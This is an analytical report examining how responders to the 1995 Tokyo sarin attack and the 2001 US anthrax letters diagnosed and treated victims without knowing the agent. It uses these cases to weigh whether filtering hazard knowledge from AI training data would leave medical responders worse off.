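# Chemical, biological and radiological incidents where responders lacked agent-specific knowledge, and what they imply for AI models trained without hazard knowledge

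## How responders deal with an unknown agent, and why AI filtering raises the question

A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) incident is an accident or attack in which a poison, a germ or a radioactive material harms people or threatens to. In several well-documented incidents, the doctors, ambulance crews, police and health officials who dealt with the first victims did not know the cause. Developers can now deliberately create a similar gap in a general AI model's knowledge by removing text about dangerous substances from its training data, so that the model is less useful to someone who wants a weapon. But a doctor who cannot explain a patient's illness might turn to the same model. Do past emergencies suggest that responders would be worse off without that knowledge?

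A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which developers adjust it until it predicts well how a very large body of text continues. Hazard filtering means removing documents or passages on dangerous subjects from that text before training. It differs from refusal, where a model withholds an answer it may well be able to give. A filtered model can still work with in-context information, meaning text that a user or a search tool gives it at the time of use, such as a page from a poisons database. Much writing on hazards is useful both for causing harm and for treating it. For example, an account of how a nerve agent stops breathing is of some use to a poisoner but far more useful to an emergency doctor. Experiments are needed to find out where a filter can separate the two uses.

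Most of the evidence about defenders comes from four incidents: the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995, the anthrax letters in the US mail in 2001, the polonium poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko in London in 2006, and the attack on Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury in 2018 with a Novichok, one of a group of Soviet-designed nerve agents. Three more make the lessons harder to draw: the further Novichok poisonings at Amesbury in 2018, the radiation accident at Goiânia in Brazil in 1987, and the Moscow theatre siege of 2002. How much the missing knowledge mattered in each incident depends on how much responders can do without it, which is a good deal.

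### From the first patient to a confirmed agent

British crews start by counting casualties. *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents* (Gent and Milton, 2018), a handbook for first responders and emergency departments, advises them to approach one casualty normally and two with caution. If three or more people are down and nobody knows why, crews should hold back and assume contamination. The rule requires no toxicology, but it will rarely detect a covert poisoning of one or two people. In the Skripal case, crews would have counted two casualties. *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess* (Hughes, 2025), written for the public inquiry, recounts that at Amesbury Sturgess collapsed in the morning and her partner fell ill later the same day. Each crew there could have counted only one casualty.

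The first protective measures do not depend on the agent either. NHS England's January 2026 guidance, *The management of self-presenters from incidents involving hazardous materials*, is meant for receptionists and security guards as much as for clinicians. Staff should move a contaminated person away from others, preferably outdoors, and have them take off affected outer clothing and blot their skin with something dry, such as kitchen towel. They should use water only if the skin itches or hurts. All this should ideally happen within 15 minutes of contamination.

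After that, the guidance diverges. NHS England calls rapid decontamination the most critical life-saving step "in all situations", whereas the European Medicines Agency's *Guidance document on the use of medicinal products for treatment* (2024) says decontamination should never take precedence over a life-saving antidote. This conflict doesn't affect a receptionist, who has no antidote to give. A doctor may have one, and then the right order depends on knowing at least what sort of poison is involved.

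That knowledge begins as a working diagnosis, the best current guess, which doctors use to choose a treatment. For poisons, the guess doesn't have to name a chemical. Tens of thousands of chemicals can harm people, but many of them act alike, and a group of signs that points to one family of poisons is called a toxidrome. In May 2012 more than forty specialists and first responders met in Washington to agree on a common list, and Toxicology Excellence for Risk Assessment's *Report of the Toxic Chemical Syndrome Definitions and Nomenclature Workshop* (2012) records the twelve they recommended. A medic can recognise them by checking pulse, breathing, alertness, pupil size, skin and lung sounds. Treatment is much the same for all the chemicals behind one toxidrome, so doctors can start before anyone has identified the chemical.

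The participants acknowledged that some patients would be mislabelled, and they preferred to err towards over-treatment. None of them knew of significant research on whether toxidromes guide treatment well in the field. *Management of the critically poisoned patient* also notes that some poisons don't produce all the signs typical of their class, such as meperidine, an opioid painkiller that does not cause small pupils. The workshop covered large releases that make many people ill at once, and left out covert and delayed poisonings like those of Litvinenko and the Skripals.

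When the working diagnosis is wrong, the response depends on when someone treating the patients or managing the incident first suspects the right agent or family of agents. No procedure guarantees that this will happen. In an older British guide, *Chemical biological radiological and nuclear incidents management*, a doctor whose patient has "unusual, unexpected, or unexplained" signs takes the case to a senior colleague, who can consult a toxicologist, a microbiologist or a radiation physicist. Local health officials can also bring in national experts. These steps are sensible, but choosing among the specialists already requires a guess about whether the cause is a chemical, a germ or radiation.

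Laboratory confirmation of the agent or its family seldom arrives in time to shape the first treatment. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) can screen blood and urine for up to 150 chemical agents, but preparing and analysing the samples takes too long to help during a mass-casualty emergency, according to *Radiation and Chemical Program Research for Multi-Utility and Repurposed Countermeasures*, a paper on the work of US health agencies. Until the results arrive, doctors base treatment on the toxidrome, the pattern of signs and symptoms that points to a type of poison.

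### Nerve agents, their antidotes and the resemblance to opioids

Nerve agents, such as sarin, VX and the Novichoks, are organophosphorus chemicals that states developed as weapons. They all act on the body in the same basic way. Nerves send signals to muscles, glands and other nerves by releasing acetylcholine, which is then cleared by the enzyme acetylcholinesterase, a form of cholinesterase. Nerve agents block this enzyme, so acetylcholine builds up and overstimulates the organs it controls until they tire.

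As a result, the pupils usually shrink to pinpoints, and vision becomes dim and painful. The eyes, nose, mouth and airways run with fluid, and patients sweat, vomit and lose control of their bladder and bowel. The heart often slows. Muscles twitch and then weaken, and a badly poisoned patient may convulse and fall into a coma. Patients die when their breathing fails, because the airways tighten and fill with fluid, the breathing muscles give out and the brain stops driving them. These signs vary with the route and size of the exposure, and Gent and Milton warn that the pupils sometimes widen instead of shrinking.

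Organophosphorus insecticides block the same enzyme as nerve agents, so much of what a doctor needs to know about nerve agents is part of ordinary medicine. *Next Generation Nerve Agents* (2019) reports that US poison centres logged 2,326 mentions of organophosphate insecticides alone in 2017. It is an interview by ASPR TRACIE, a US government information service for emergency planners, with two officials who had met some of the Salisbury clinicians and responders. A filter that spared the literature on pesticide poisoning would leave the toxidrome and the antidotes in an AI model's training data.

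Atropine is the main life-saving drug. It blocks the action of acetylcholine on the glands, airways and heart, so secretions dry up, breathing eases and the pulse recovers. Doctors repeat the dose until the lungs are clear. The pupils are a poor guide because they can stay small for days. Atropine doesn't unblock the enzyme or relieve the muscle weakness, so doctors add an oxime such as pralidoxime, which frees the enzyme from the agent so that it can work again.

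Oximes stop working once the blocked enzyme undergoes a further chemical change, known as aging. This takes minutes with the nerve agent soman and much longer with others, so OpenAnesthesia's *Nerve Agents (Nerve Gas)* recommends giving the drug early. Hughes heard expert evidence that Novichoks probably block the enzyme irreversibly, so oximes may work even less well against them. Benzodiazepines control the convulsions, and a ventilator supports breathing until the patient can breathe unaided.

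An opioid overdose can look much like nerve agent poisoning at first sight. Heroin, fentanyl and related drugs act on different receptors, but they also cause pinpoint pupils, unconsciousness and failing breathing. In a textbook case, the nerve agent patient is wet and twitching, while the opioid patient is still and breathing too little. Real patients are harder to tell apart. According to the officials in the ASPR TRACIE interview, the Skripals had small pupils, slow or slightly slow heart rates and a vacant stare, but their lungs were clear and the heavy sweating came later.

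British advice from July 2018, four months after the Skripals collapsed, describes the signs differently. Gent and Winter (2018), in *Briefing note for Emergency Departments*, called the signs in the cases up to then typical of organophosphate poisoning and listed breathing impaired by secretions among them. Their note also covers the Amesbury patients, which may explain some of the difference. But their list repeats the general nerve agent chart in Gent and Milton's handbook almost word for word, so the interview is probably the better source on how the Skripals looked in the first hours.

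Overdoses are also far more common than nerve agent attacks, so a doctor can reasonably suspect opioids first. Police and ambulance crews made the same assumption in both Salisbury and Amesbury. The antidotes can help identify the poison. Gent and Winter advise a trial of naloxone, the opioid antidote, in rapidly rising doses. If the patient does not respond, the doctor should give atropine and call for specialist help. A good response to atropine points strongly to a nerve agent, but atropine makes patients worse if the poison is an anticholinergic, which has roughly the opposite effects to a nerve agent.

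A cholinesterase test shows whether the enzyme is blocked, which points to the family of poison but not the exact agent. To identify the agent, a specialist laboratory must look for chemical traces of nerve agents it already knows. Gent and Winter note that normal cholinesterase levels are poorly defined and shift over the day, so the result means little in a person without symptoms. The test is not part of a routine work-up outside certain occupations, so in practice somebody has to suspect a nerve agent before ordering it.

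### Where the family is enough and where it is not

Early treatment of a chemical casualty depends mostly on knowing the agent's family, and some of it requires even less information. General intensive care, including ventilation, fluids and drugs to maintain blood pressure, did much to keep the Skripals alive through the first day. Mark Sutter, one of the two officials in the ASPR TRACIE interview, said, "We don't necessarily have to know the substance ..."

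How staff should protect themselves, however, depends on the specific agent, because members of one family behave differently outside the body. Sarin evaporates readily, and after the Japanese attacks, hospital staff without protective equipment fell ill from vapour that came off their patients' clothes. Novichoks hardly evaporate, and Gent and Winter judged gowns, visors and two pairs of gloves sufficient for treating patients exposed to them. They warned that more volatile nerve agents call for other precautions, including undressing patients before they enter the department. For the public, however, a Novichok's low volatility increases the danger, because it stays on whatever it touches and spreads by contact, while sarin disperses. Officials who know only that the substance is a nerve agent therefore cannot say how long a place will remain dangerous or what people should avoid handling.

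The timing of symptoms also depends on the exact agent. Under Gent and Milton's general sheet on nerve agents, a doctor can discharge a patient who has only eye symptoms if nothing gets worse within two hours of exposure. For Novichoks, Gent and Winter wrote that patients typically present after a delay of up to six hours, and asked departments to investigate any illness within twelve. Susan Cibulsky, the other official in the interview, spoke of delays of hours or even days after skin contact. A doctor who recognised a nerve agent but mistook which one it was could send someone home too early.

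Knowing an agent's family helps responders less with biological agents than with chemical ones. The European Medicines Agency sorts chemical agents into groups with similar effects and treatments. Its companion volume on biological agents, *Guidance Document on the Use of Medicinal Products for Treatment and Prophylaxis* (2024), covers ten specific agents individually and sets aside others, including the plant toxin ricin, for which it can recommend no treatment.

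### Three kinds of gap

Agent-specific knowledge is what responders must know about one substance or organism, or its close family, to recognise, test for, treat or contain it. Responders can lack this knowledge for quite different reasons.

- Unknown: nobody has it. The Salisbury doctors believed that pralidoxime helped the Skripals even though they started it a day or more into treatment, and no one can say whether or how it did.
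- Undelivered: someone has it, but the responders do not. A police officer knew that the man in the Salisbury hospital had been a Russian spy, and the doctors changed course only after that news reached them.
- Withheld: someone has it and restricts it. Scientists have circulated the exact structures of Novichoks only narrowly, and Hughes left them out of the inquiry's public report so as not to help anyone make more.

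An AI model cannot supply knowledge that nobody has discovered. On most views, it should not supply knowledge that governments restrict for good reason, and a doctor can give atropine without knowing a structural formula anyway. A model with hazard knowledge might still help when the information is available but has not reached the responder. It would then compete with other substitute sources, meaning any person, laboratory, document, database or broadcast that supplies what a responder lacks. British doctors already have a 24-hour poisons phone service, the online poisons database TOXBASE, and Gent and Milton's handbook, whose agent sheets a hospital can print and hand to staff.

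Only the cases can show whether such sources are good enough. The questions for each case are what the responders first believed, what knowledge they lacked, whether it existed anywhere at the time, when and how it reached them, and what harm the delay caused. The last is the hardest to answer, because a patient on a ventilator may be getting most of the right care under the wrong diagnosis, while more people come into contact with the unidentified agent on a door handle or in a sorting office.

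## Sarin in the Tokyo subway, 1995

At about 8 a.m. on Monday 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in five subway cars on three lines in central Tokyo. More than 5,000 people fell ill. St. Luke's International Hospital took in more victims than any other hospital. It is about 400 metres from Tsukiji station, where many of them came up to the street. The hospital's doctors probably gave the first doses of atropine before anyone told them what the poison was.

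Accounts of the attack give different death tolls, mainly because they were written at different times and some of the severely injured died later. The Los Angeles Times' *Poison Fumes in Tokyo Subway Kill 6, Hurt 900* gave the toll on the day of the attack. A week later, the newspaper's *Luck Played Role in Aid for Victims* put it at 10, with a few patients still in comas. Medical papers from the 1990s usually give 12. *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* (2020) cites a police count of 13, and Japanese news reports now give 14.

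### The morning at St. Luke's

Much of the timeline comes from *聖路加国際病院 石松 伸一院長の手記*, a memoir dated November 2024 by Shinichi Ishimatsu, who was deputy head of the emergency department at St. Luke's in 1995. At 8:16 the fire department, which also dispatches Tokyo's ambulances, called the hospital on a direct line. It reported what seemed to be an explosion and fire at Kayabacho station and asked how many severe casualties the hospital could take. Ishimatsu offered to take four or five, asked the night staff to stay on and prepared for burns and blast injuries. Jiji Press' *Ex-ER Doctor Recalls Fear Treating Victims in 1995 Sarin Attack* (2025) gives the same time and message. Other hospitals also heard that gas had exploded and prepared for carbon monoxide poisoning as well, Shertz writes in *Nerve Agent MCI*, summarising a 1998 paper by Tetsu Okumura, another St. Luke's emergency doctor,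 and his colleagues.

At about 8:25 the hospital's first three sarin patients walked in with sore eyes. Ishimatsu reasoned that anyone who could walk was not badly hurt, and had them wait because he was expecting explosion victims. He still regrets not asking why three people had arrived with sore eyes at the same time. The British rule of counting unexplained casualties would probably not have helped him, since all three could walk and he thought he already knew what had happened.

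The first ambulance arrived at about 8:40. The patient was short of breath and complained of painful eyes, but had no wounds and did not smell of smoke. The crew couldn't explain the symptoms. They had not been inside the station and had picked out the sickest-looking person from a crowd lying on the street. Ishimatsu wondered whether it was tear gas, which criminals often used at the time. Then a passing motorist and a fire department publicity van each brought in a patient in cardiac arrest, which tear gas does not cause. The staff began resuscitation without a diagnosis, and Ishimatsu used the public address system to call in doctors and nurses from other departments. At about 9:30 the hospital's director, Shigeaki Hinohara, cancelled the day's ordinary work, including planned operations, and sent all available staff to help.

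In its next message, the fire department wrongly reported that the substance seemed to be acetonitrile, an industrial solvent. Shertz puts this message about two hours after the attack, which would be around ten o'clock, and the Los Angeles Times' report from that day attributes the identification to the police. The mistake could have done more harm than the earlier report of an explosion, because a doctor who believed it would have had no reason to give atropine.

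Ishimatsu didn't believe the message that the poison was acetonitrile, because these patients looked nothing like the solvent poisoning cases he had seen before. They had sore eyes, dim vision and trouble breathing, and some felt sick. They strongly resembled the people with organophosphate pesticide poisoning he had often treated in an earlier job, but they lacked the petrol-like smell he associated with such cases. (The smell probably comes from the solvents in farm pesticides, so a pure nerve agent would not have it.) He had not settled on a cause, but decided to treat the small pupils and drooling with atropine. Shertz instead says the doctors disbelieved the message because they saw no sign of methaemoglobinaemia, a change in the blood that stops it carrying oxygen properly. Ishimatsu recalls that some of the staff did believe the message, and he has since taught himself to start from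 the patient and distrust the first report.

If Shertz has the time of that message right and Ishimatsu has the order of events right, patients first received atropine after 10 a.m., well over an hour after the first ambulance arrived. Ishimatsu already had experience with organophosphates, and the signs that led him to suspect them were present from the start. The false report of an explosion, the idea that the agent was tear gas and the large number of people arriving probably all delayed him.

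### The call from Matsumoto and the decision on pralidoxime

Japanese doctors had treated sarin patients before the Tokyo attack. On 27 June 1994 someone released sarin in a residential area of Matsumoto, a city north-west of Tokyo. Morita, Yanagisawa and colleagues (1995), in *Sarin poisoning in Matsumoto, Japan*, counted about 600 people poisoned, of whom 58 went into hospital and seven died, and found low cholinesterase in the severe cases. *The Lancet* published their paper in July 1995, four months after the Tokyo attack. Akira Yamagata (2021), in *地下鉄サリン事件２６年 失われる記録 "次"への備えは*, explained for the broadcaster NHK that Shinshu University, the local medical association and the city had agreed straight after the Matsumoto incident to keep the clinical records in case it happened again, and that the university already had a draft report when Tokyo was attacked.

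Nobuo Yanagisawa, the director of Shinshu University's hospital, saw the television pictures from Tokyo and telephoned Hinohara at about eleven o'clock. He said that the cause might be sarin because the symptoms matched those in Matsumoto, and promised to fax a summary of how his hospital had treated its patients.

Ishimatsu places the decision to use atropine before this call, but a Los Angeles Times story a week later reported that the St. Luke's doctors did not recognise the symptoms or start giving atropine until Yanagisawa rang. Toshiaki Saito, a hospital official, told the paper that few of the younger doctors had even heard of nerve gas. That may well be true, but they did not need to know about nerve gas to treat the patients. The hospital survey discussed below found that most hospitals were already treating patients for organophosphate poisoning when they learned the agent was sarin.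 The call probably gave the St. Luke's doctors confidence, the name of the agent and some idea of what to expect. It let them tell patients, for instance, that their eyesight would return within a week to a month.

The police announcement came at almost the same time. According to the survey, the head of the Metropolitan Police named sarin on television at 11:00, and Shertz also puts the identification three hours after the attack. Ishimatsu remembers hearing about it after 11:30, but he was writing 29 years later about second-hand news from a very busy morning, so the earlier time is more likely. If so, it is hard to say whether St. Luke's first heard the name from Matsumoto or from the television.

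Neither source settled whether to give pralidoxime, the drug that frees the blocked enzyme. More help came at about 10:30, when doctors and nurses arrived from the Self-Defense Forces Central Hospital. One of the doctors had brought notes from a military medical school's lectures on chemical weapons, and according to them, pralidoxime worked against sarin. Ishimatsu still hesitated because the drug can make some organophosphate poisonings worse, he knew of no paper on giving it to a sarin patient, and the Matsumoto doctors had not used it. St. Luke's had seven vials, left over from a pesticide case the year before.

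Atropine had not stopped the muscle twitching, which fits the way it works, so a doctor in intensive care asked to try pralidoxime. Ishimatsu gave the order, thinking that he might have to leave medicine if it went wrong. The doctor soon reported that the twitching had stopped. One patient's improvement is weak evidence, but twitching is a symptom that pralidoxime should relieve. Swedish and Japanese observers also found signs of a benefit. Rutting, Henmi and colleagues reported in *The Sarin Disaster in Tokyo* that doctors gave severe cases up to five times as much atropine per hour when they were not also giving pralidoxime, although the patients compared were not matched.

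The time of the first dose is uncertain. *Emergency Report* (Okumura, Takasu and colleagues, 1995) reported that patients received atropine and pralidoxime within three hours of exposure, which would mean by about eleven. Ishimatsu gives no time, but describes the dose after describing the police announcement. The first dose was probably given around eleven or in the following hour.

Blood tests seem to have played little part in these decisions. Ohbu, Yamashina and colleagues (1997), in *Sarin poisoning on Tokyo subway*, found extremely low cholinesterase in the five most severely ill patients at St. Luke's, all of whom also had very small pupils. But Ishimatsu does not mention the test in explaining his choice of atropine. The test would have been less useful for milder patients anyway. *Relationship between pupil size and acetylcholinesterase activity in patients exposed to sarin* (1997)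 covered 80 people at another city hospital who had breathed the vapour. Fifty had small pupils but only 34 had cholinesterase below the normal range, so checking pupils would have identified more of them than the blood test did.

Toru Saito, a doctor elsewhere in the city, may have thought of sarin sooner. In *Der Untergrundkrieg*, the German edition of Haruki Murakami's book of interviews about the attack, Saito's interview has a title that means "I guessed sarin or cyanide straight away". Even a correct guess would have helped only his own patients unless he could tell others, and communication was the hardest part of the response that morning.

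### How other hospitals learned the name

Shirakawa's team at Ehime University sent questionnaires to 210 hospitals and clinics about the information they received and gave out on the day of the attack. In *Information Disorder in Hospitals During the Tokyo Sarin Attack in 1995*, Shirakawa, Ochi and colleagues reported that 145 of them (73%) first learned the poison's name from the television announcement. A lecture slide hosted by the University of Pittsburgh gives the figure as 145 of 210, which is 69%. The survey's other percentages fit a total of 210, so the most likely explanation is that only about 199 places answered this question, though the original abstract gives no separate total for it.

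The wait for the name did less harm than this suggests. According to the same slides, 106 of the 210 places had seen their first patient before eleven o'clock. Many of the others would have lost nothing by waiting for the news, because they had nobody to treat yet. Shirakawa and colleagues also found that the places that learned the name from television had already begun treating patients for organophosphate poisoning. Like Ishimatsu, those doctors seem to have worked from the signs.

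Only 19 places, or 9%, had any medical documents on sarin poisoning. Half of the hospitals that admitted more than 50 casualties had previously treated no more than a few cases of acute organophosphate poisoning, so Ishimatsu's years with pesticide patients gave him an advantage that many of his colleagues elsewhere lacked.

Japan did have the knowledge, and most of it reached hospitals and clinics over the course of the day. Three-quarters of them received advice on treatment, usually by fax. The Japan Poison Information Center supplied the most, followed by medical colleges. Another University of Pittsburgh slide also lists the police, fire departments, medical associations, other hospitals and the government among those who passed on the agent's name. Several hospitals called St. Luke's to ask what it was giving its patients. But the poison center was hard to reach when it was most needed.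 Seventy-three places asked for its advice that day, and its lines were constantly busy for several hours.

Ishimatsu's colleagues, including Okumura and Miyanoki, drew a lesson from this sort of bottleneck in *The Tokyo Subway Sarin Attack from the Disaster Control Viewpoint*, warning that it is dangerous to concentrate information in one place. The police, who had some ability to detect chemicals, held the most valuable information, but by Shertz's account they never told the hospitals directly what they had found. *Lessons Learned from the Tokyo Subway Sarin Attack* blames the strict vertical divisions in Japanese society, which left the fire service, police, city government and hospitals to act separately. As a result, television twice served as an alert system, first when Yanagisawa saw the victims on it and then when doctors learned from it what was wrong with their patients.

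Staff at one university hospital waited six hours for confirmation that they were dealing with sarin, according to *Gaps in Prehospital Care for Patients Exposed to a Chemical Attack*, a systematic review. Many of the doctors there were poisoned too.

### Contaminated patients and sick staff

Treating patients based on their clinical signs did not protect the people who treated them. Nobody decontaminated casualties before they left the stations, and they arrived at St. Luke's in the same clothes. When the hospital's 80 free beds were full, a deputy director opened a second-floor hall that also served as a chapel, and staff put some of the sicker patients there because it had long benches. The hall had no windows and poor ventilation, so sarin evaporating from the patients' clothes built up in the room.

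In a later survey, half the staff who had worked in the hall reported symptoms, more than anywhere else in the hospital. Ohbu and colleagues found some physical abnormality in more than 20% of all house staff. Ishimatsu describes mostly headaches and small pupils, but at least one nurse, Kiyo Shibata, became a patient in her own hospital.

Doctors at the university hospital fared worse. *Secondary exposure of medical staff to sarin vapor in the emergency room* (1995) studied the 15 doctors who worked in its emergency room. While they were resuscitating two victims, 13 of them noticed symptoms at the same time. Six needed atropine, and one needed pralidoxime, a drug that most of the city's hospitals did not have.

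Of the 1,364 ambulance staff sent to the stations, about 135 (9.9%) also had acute symptoms and went to hospital for assessment. They seem to have breathed vapour from their patients' clothes in closed ambulances. Once someone noticed this, crews were ordered to drive with all the windows open. According to FEMA, the US emergency management agency, the police took about forty minutes to tell rescuers in the subway to wear gas masks.

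St. Luke's began taking off patients' coats, hats and scarves and sealing them in plastic bags only after it learned that the agent was sarin, when most of the patients were already inside. Learning the name prompted the right action, but staff could have taken it without knowing the name. NHS England now asks receptionists to do much the same for any contaminated person, whatever the substance. At nine o'clock, the St. Luke's staff lacked a clear idea that their patients were carrying a dangerous chemical in on their clothes. They had prepared for burns and blast injuries. Ishimatsu began to doubt that there had been an explosion as soon as he saw the first ambulance patient, but he did not yet have another explanation.

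Some knowledge of sarin would still have helped, since a solvent spill or a pesticide case does not normally make a dozen doctors ill at once. The Matsumoto attack had already shown the danger. *Sarin poisoning of a rescue team in the Matsumoto sarin incident* (1997) found that 18 of the 52 rescuers were affected, including one who needed hospital treatment after working in contaminated areas for about five hours. But that study was published two years after the Tokyo attack. Yanagisawa's call could have included the warning, but the chapel was probably full by then.

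Decontamination at the stations would have missed most of the victims. Rutting and colleagues counted 730 people who reached St. Luke's, only 64 of them by ambulance. Another 40 or 50 came on buses that the fire brigade had arranged, and the rest came on foot or in private cars. For this reason, *The Tokyo subway sarin attack* (1998), the second paper in a three-part series on disaster management after the attack, assigned decontamination to hospitals. It recommended that every Japanese hospital prepare an emergency decontamination area, keep chemical-resistant suits and masks, and plan the ventilation of its treatment areas when it is built. Ishimatsu says that hospitals now routinely sort casualties outdoors, in tents.

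### What the delay cost

Ohbu and colleagues give the standard count for St. Luke's, 641 victims seen on the day. Five arrived with their breathing or heart stopped, of whom two died and three recovered completely. Another 106, four of them pregnant, were admitted with mild to moderate poisoning. The others went home after six hours of observation. Ishimatsu gives a total of 640, as do Okumura, Takasu and colleagues, while Rutting and colleagues give 730 and the Los Angeles Times gives 1,410. Such large gaps are not surprising, because the hospital abandoned registration that morning and Ishimatsu later walked round the building with a few clerks, asking people their names.

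Okumura, Takasu and colleagues reported that about 95% of the patients at St. Luke's had recovered and left within two to four days. Two patients died. One never responded to resuscitation. The other was revived but had severe brain damage from lack of oxygen and died on the 23rd day. Both had stopped or nearly stopped breathing before any doctor at the hospital could have given them a drug, so an earlier diagnosis in the emergency room would probably not have saved either of them.

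Help in the street might have saved lives. Rutting and colleagues, who counted ten deaths at the time, reported that nine occurred at the scene. One patient who reached St. Luke's in cardiac arrest had still been breathing when rescuers put them in the van. Such patients most needed help breathing, but Japanese ambulance crews had to get a doctor's permission before inserting an airway device or a drip. The doctor who gave permission worked in a control centre that the scale of the attack had thrown into confusion. According to Shertz, crews inserted no breathing tubes, and only one patient got a drip before reaching hospital, because a doctor happened to be at the scene and ordered it. Those deaths owe more to the rules on what crews could do without a doctor's permission than to ignorance of sarin.

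The stronger case for harm from the late announcement concerns pralidoxime. According to the Pittsburgh slides, many patients lost the chance to receive it because of the delay. This is plausible up to a point. Doctors have traditionally thought oximes most useful within an hour of exposure, though *Creating realistic nerve agent victim profiles for computer simulation* notes that patients who start later still benefit a good deal. To treat patients within that hour, a St. Luke's doctor would have had to recognise the poison within about twenty minutes of the first ambulance's arrival. And 156 of the 210 hospitals and clinics that Shirakawa and colleagues surveyed, or 74%, had none of the drug in stock. Doctors there could not have given it from stock even if they had learned the poison's name at nine o'clock.

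Identifying sarin earlier would have started the search for pralidoxime earlier. When the head of the St. Luke's pharmacy told a wholesaler that the hospital would need large amounts, an employee of the firm boarded a bullet train in Nagoya with the local stock, and staff from other branches handed over theirs at stations along the way. With two hours' more notice, the drug might have reached Tokyo two hours sooner. This would have made little difference to most patients, since a single dose of atropine was enough for the mild cases, but it might have helped a few of the severe ones.

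It also helped that the patients all had the same symptoms. Kenji Sakurai, the hospital's vice president, thought this was very lucky, because an explosion or an earthquake would have required different treatment for each person. Once Ishimatsu had matched one patient to the pesticide cases he remembered, he had a working diagnosis for several hundred.

Ignorance probably did more harm outside the hospitals. FEMA reports that trains kept running to schedule after the control centre had heard of a serious problem, and that this spread the contamination to more lines and stations and to hundreds of people. A subway official who carried a leaking package off a train died almost at once. At another station, a worker fell ill after trying to mop up the liquid. Both needed a warning to leave the liquid alone, even one that did not identify it as sarin, but nobody was in a position to give one in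 the first minutes.

Nobody put the records together, so it is hard to be more exact. After the Matsumoto attack, the doctors and the city kept their charts and followed survivors for twenty years. Yamagata found that in Tokyo the charts stayed with the many hospitals involved, which had to keep them for only five years, and some hospitals threw them away. When a government research team was working out how much antidote to stock in case of a sarin attack on the new Olympic stadium, it had no basic data on how quickly the 1995 victims had become ill and had to estimate this from the literature.

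## Anthrax in the US mail, 2001

In September and October 2001, someone posted at least four letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died. *U.S. Postal Service* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counts eleven cases of skin anthrax, which antibiotics usually cure, and eleven of inhalation anthrax, which is caused by breathing in spores and is often fatal. All five people who died had inhalation anthrax. Nine of the 22 patients worked for the Postal Service, and two of those nine died.

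In Tokyo, doctors started the right treatment before they knew what the poison was. In 2001, American officials knew the agent more than two weeks before the first postal worker died, because a hospital in Florida had recognised it. Textbooks and laboratory procedures already contained the clinical knowledge this took, including what anthrax does to a patient, how to identify it in a laboratory and which drugs work against it. But officials lacked knowledge about exposure. They did not know that spores could escape from a sealed letter in dangerous quantities, so they told mail sorters that they were safe.

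### The first patient

Anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals. The bacterium that causes it, *Bacillus anthracis*, can lie dormant in soil for many years as spores. The last American case of inhalation anthrax before October 2001 was in 1976. *First Case of Bioterrorism-Related Inhalational Anthrax in the United States* (Traeger, Wiersma and colleagues, 2002) lists only eight human cases of anthrax of any kind in Florida in the 20th century.

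Early on Tuesday 2 October, Robert Stevens, a 63-year-old photo editor at a tabloid publisher in Boca Raton, woke up vomiting and confused and went to an emergency room. He had been feverish and tired for days. Traeger and colleagues date the start of his illness to 30 September, while *Bioterrorism-Related Inhalational Anthrax* (2001), an account of the first ten inhalation cases, gives 27 September. The doctors diagnosed meningitis and took a sample of his spinal fluid, which contained many rod-shaped bacteria.

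Larry Bush, an infectious disease specialist, saw Stevens that morning and had anthrax on his list of possible causes. According to The Seattle Times' *How Florida doctors diagnosed anthrax* (2001), a laboratory worker named Beall called at 3 p.m. with test results. The bacteria did not move and did not break up blood cells, which cut the candidates from about 50 to half a dozen. Several of those resist penicillin, but anthrax does not, and neither did the bacteria from Stevens. Altman and Kolata's New York Times article *Anthrax Missteps Offer Guide to Fight Next Bioterror Battle* reports that Bush was already convinced by 2 p.m. Whichever time is right, anthrax was first suspected on the day Stevens reached hospital, and Bush called the county health department that day.

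The hospital also sent a specimen to the state laboratory in Jacksonville, which belonged to a CDC network. The CDC had set up a programme to prepare for bioterrorism two years earlier. According to *Anthrax, Investigation of 2001 Murders*, Philip Lee, Florida's biological defence coordinator, ran three tests at the laboratory using the CDC's procedures. Altman and Kolata report that all three were positive by 8:30 the next morning. The state and the CDC announced the confirmed result on 4 October.

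Doctors went from a confused patient to a confirmed diagnosis in about two days, although hardly any American doctor had seen the disease. They needed no new discovery or secret information. In *Public Health in the Time of Bioterrorism*, Perkins, Popovic and Yeskey (2002) of the CDC credited Bush's alertness and his prompt call to Jean Malecki, the county health director. The attacks of 11 September, three weeks earlier, had probably made Bush more alert.

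Stevens died on 5 October. A faster diagnosis would probably not have saved him, because his doctors gave him several antibiotics on the first day, including doxycycline, which the CDC later recommended for people exposed to the letters. The early suspicion of anthrax did more for other people, because it let Malecki's department begin tracing where Stevens had been about 36 hours before the final confirmation.

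Doctors elsewhere were slower. A 73-year-old colleague of Stevens, who delivered the publisher's mail, had entered another hospital on 1 October with what looked like pneumonia. His doctor reported his case on 4 October, the day of the announcement. He had already been taking antibiotics, so cultures of his blood and lung fluid grew nothing, and the CDC did not confirm anthrax until 15 October. He recovered.

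GAO's timeline shows that six people saw doctors about skin conditions between 26 September and 1 October, before Stevens sought help: two employees of the broadcaster NBC, an employee of the New York Post, the baby of an ABC employee and two New Jersey postal workers. New York's health department announced the first confirmed skin case only on 12 October. Altman and Kolata write that the city had prepared for inhalation anthrax by building links with emergency departments and with infectious disease and lung specialists, but had overlooked the dermatologists and surgeons who saw the skin cases. American doctors had diagnosed 224 cases of skin anthrax between 1944 and 1994, so the knowledge existed but had not reached the people who needed it.

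### Why officials thought postal workers were safe

On 12 October the FBI recovered the letter sent to NBC, which showed that the spores had travelled by post. The Postal Service relied on the CDC and local health departments to judge the danger to its staff, and they called the risk minimal. GAO found several reasons for this. Contaminated letters had evidently passed through the mail to Florida and New York, and no postal worker there had fallen ill. The letters that investigators had recovered were taped shut when they arrived, so the people in danger seemed to be those who opened them. Natural anthrax spores also tend to clump together and do not float easily, and scientists believed that a person had to inhale a great many of them to fall ill. The agencies accepted that handling a contaminated letter might cause skin anthrax, but expected gloves to protect against it.

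This reasoning would have been sensible in a natural outbreak, and Perkins and colleagues defended it on those grounds. They pointed out that the risk from a natural disease generally stays the same once investigators understand it, whereas an attacker can change it. They thought the spores in the October letters might have become airborne more easily than those in the September letters, or that conditions in transit might have differed between the two mailings.

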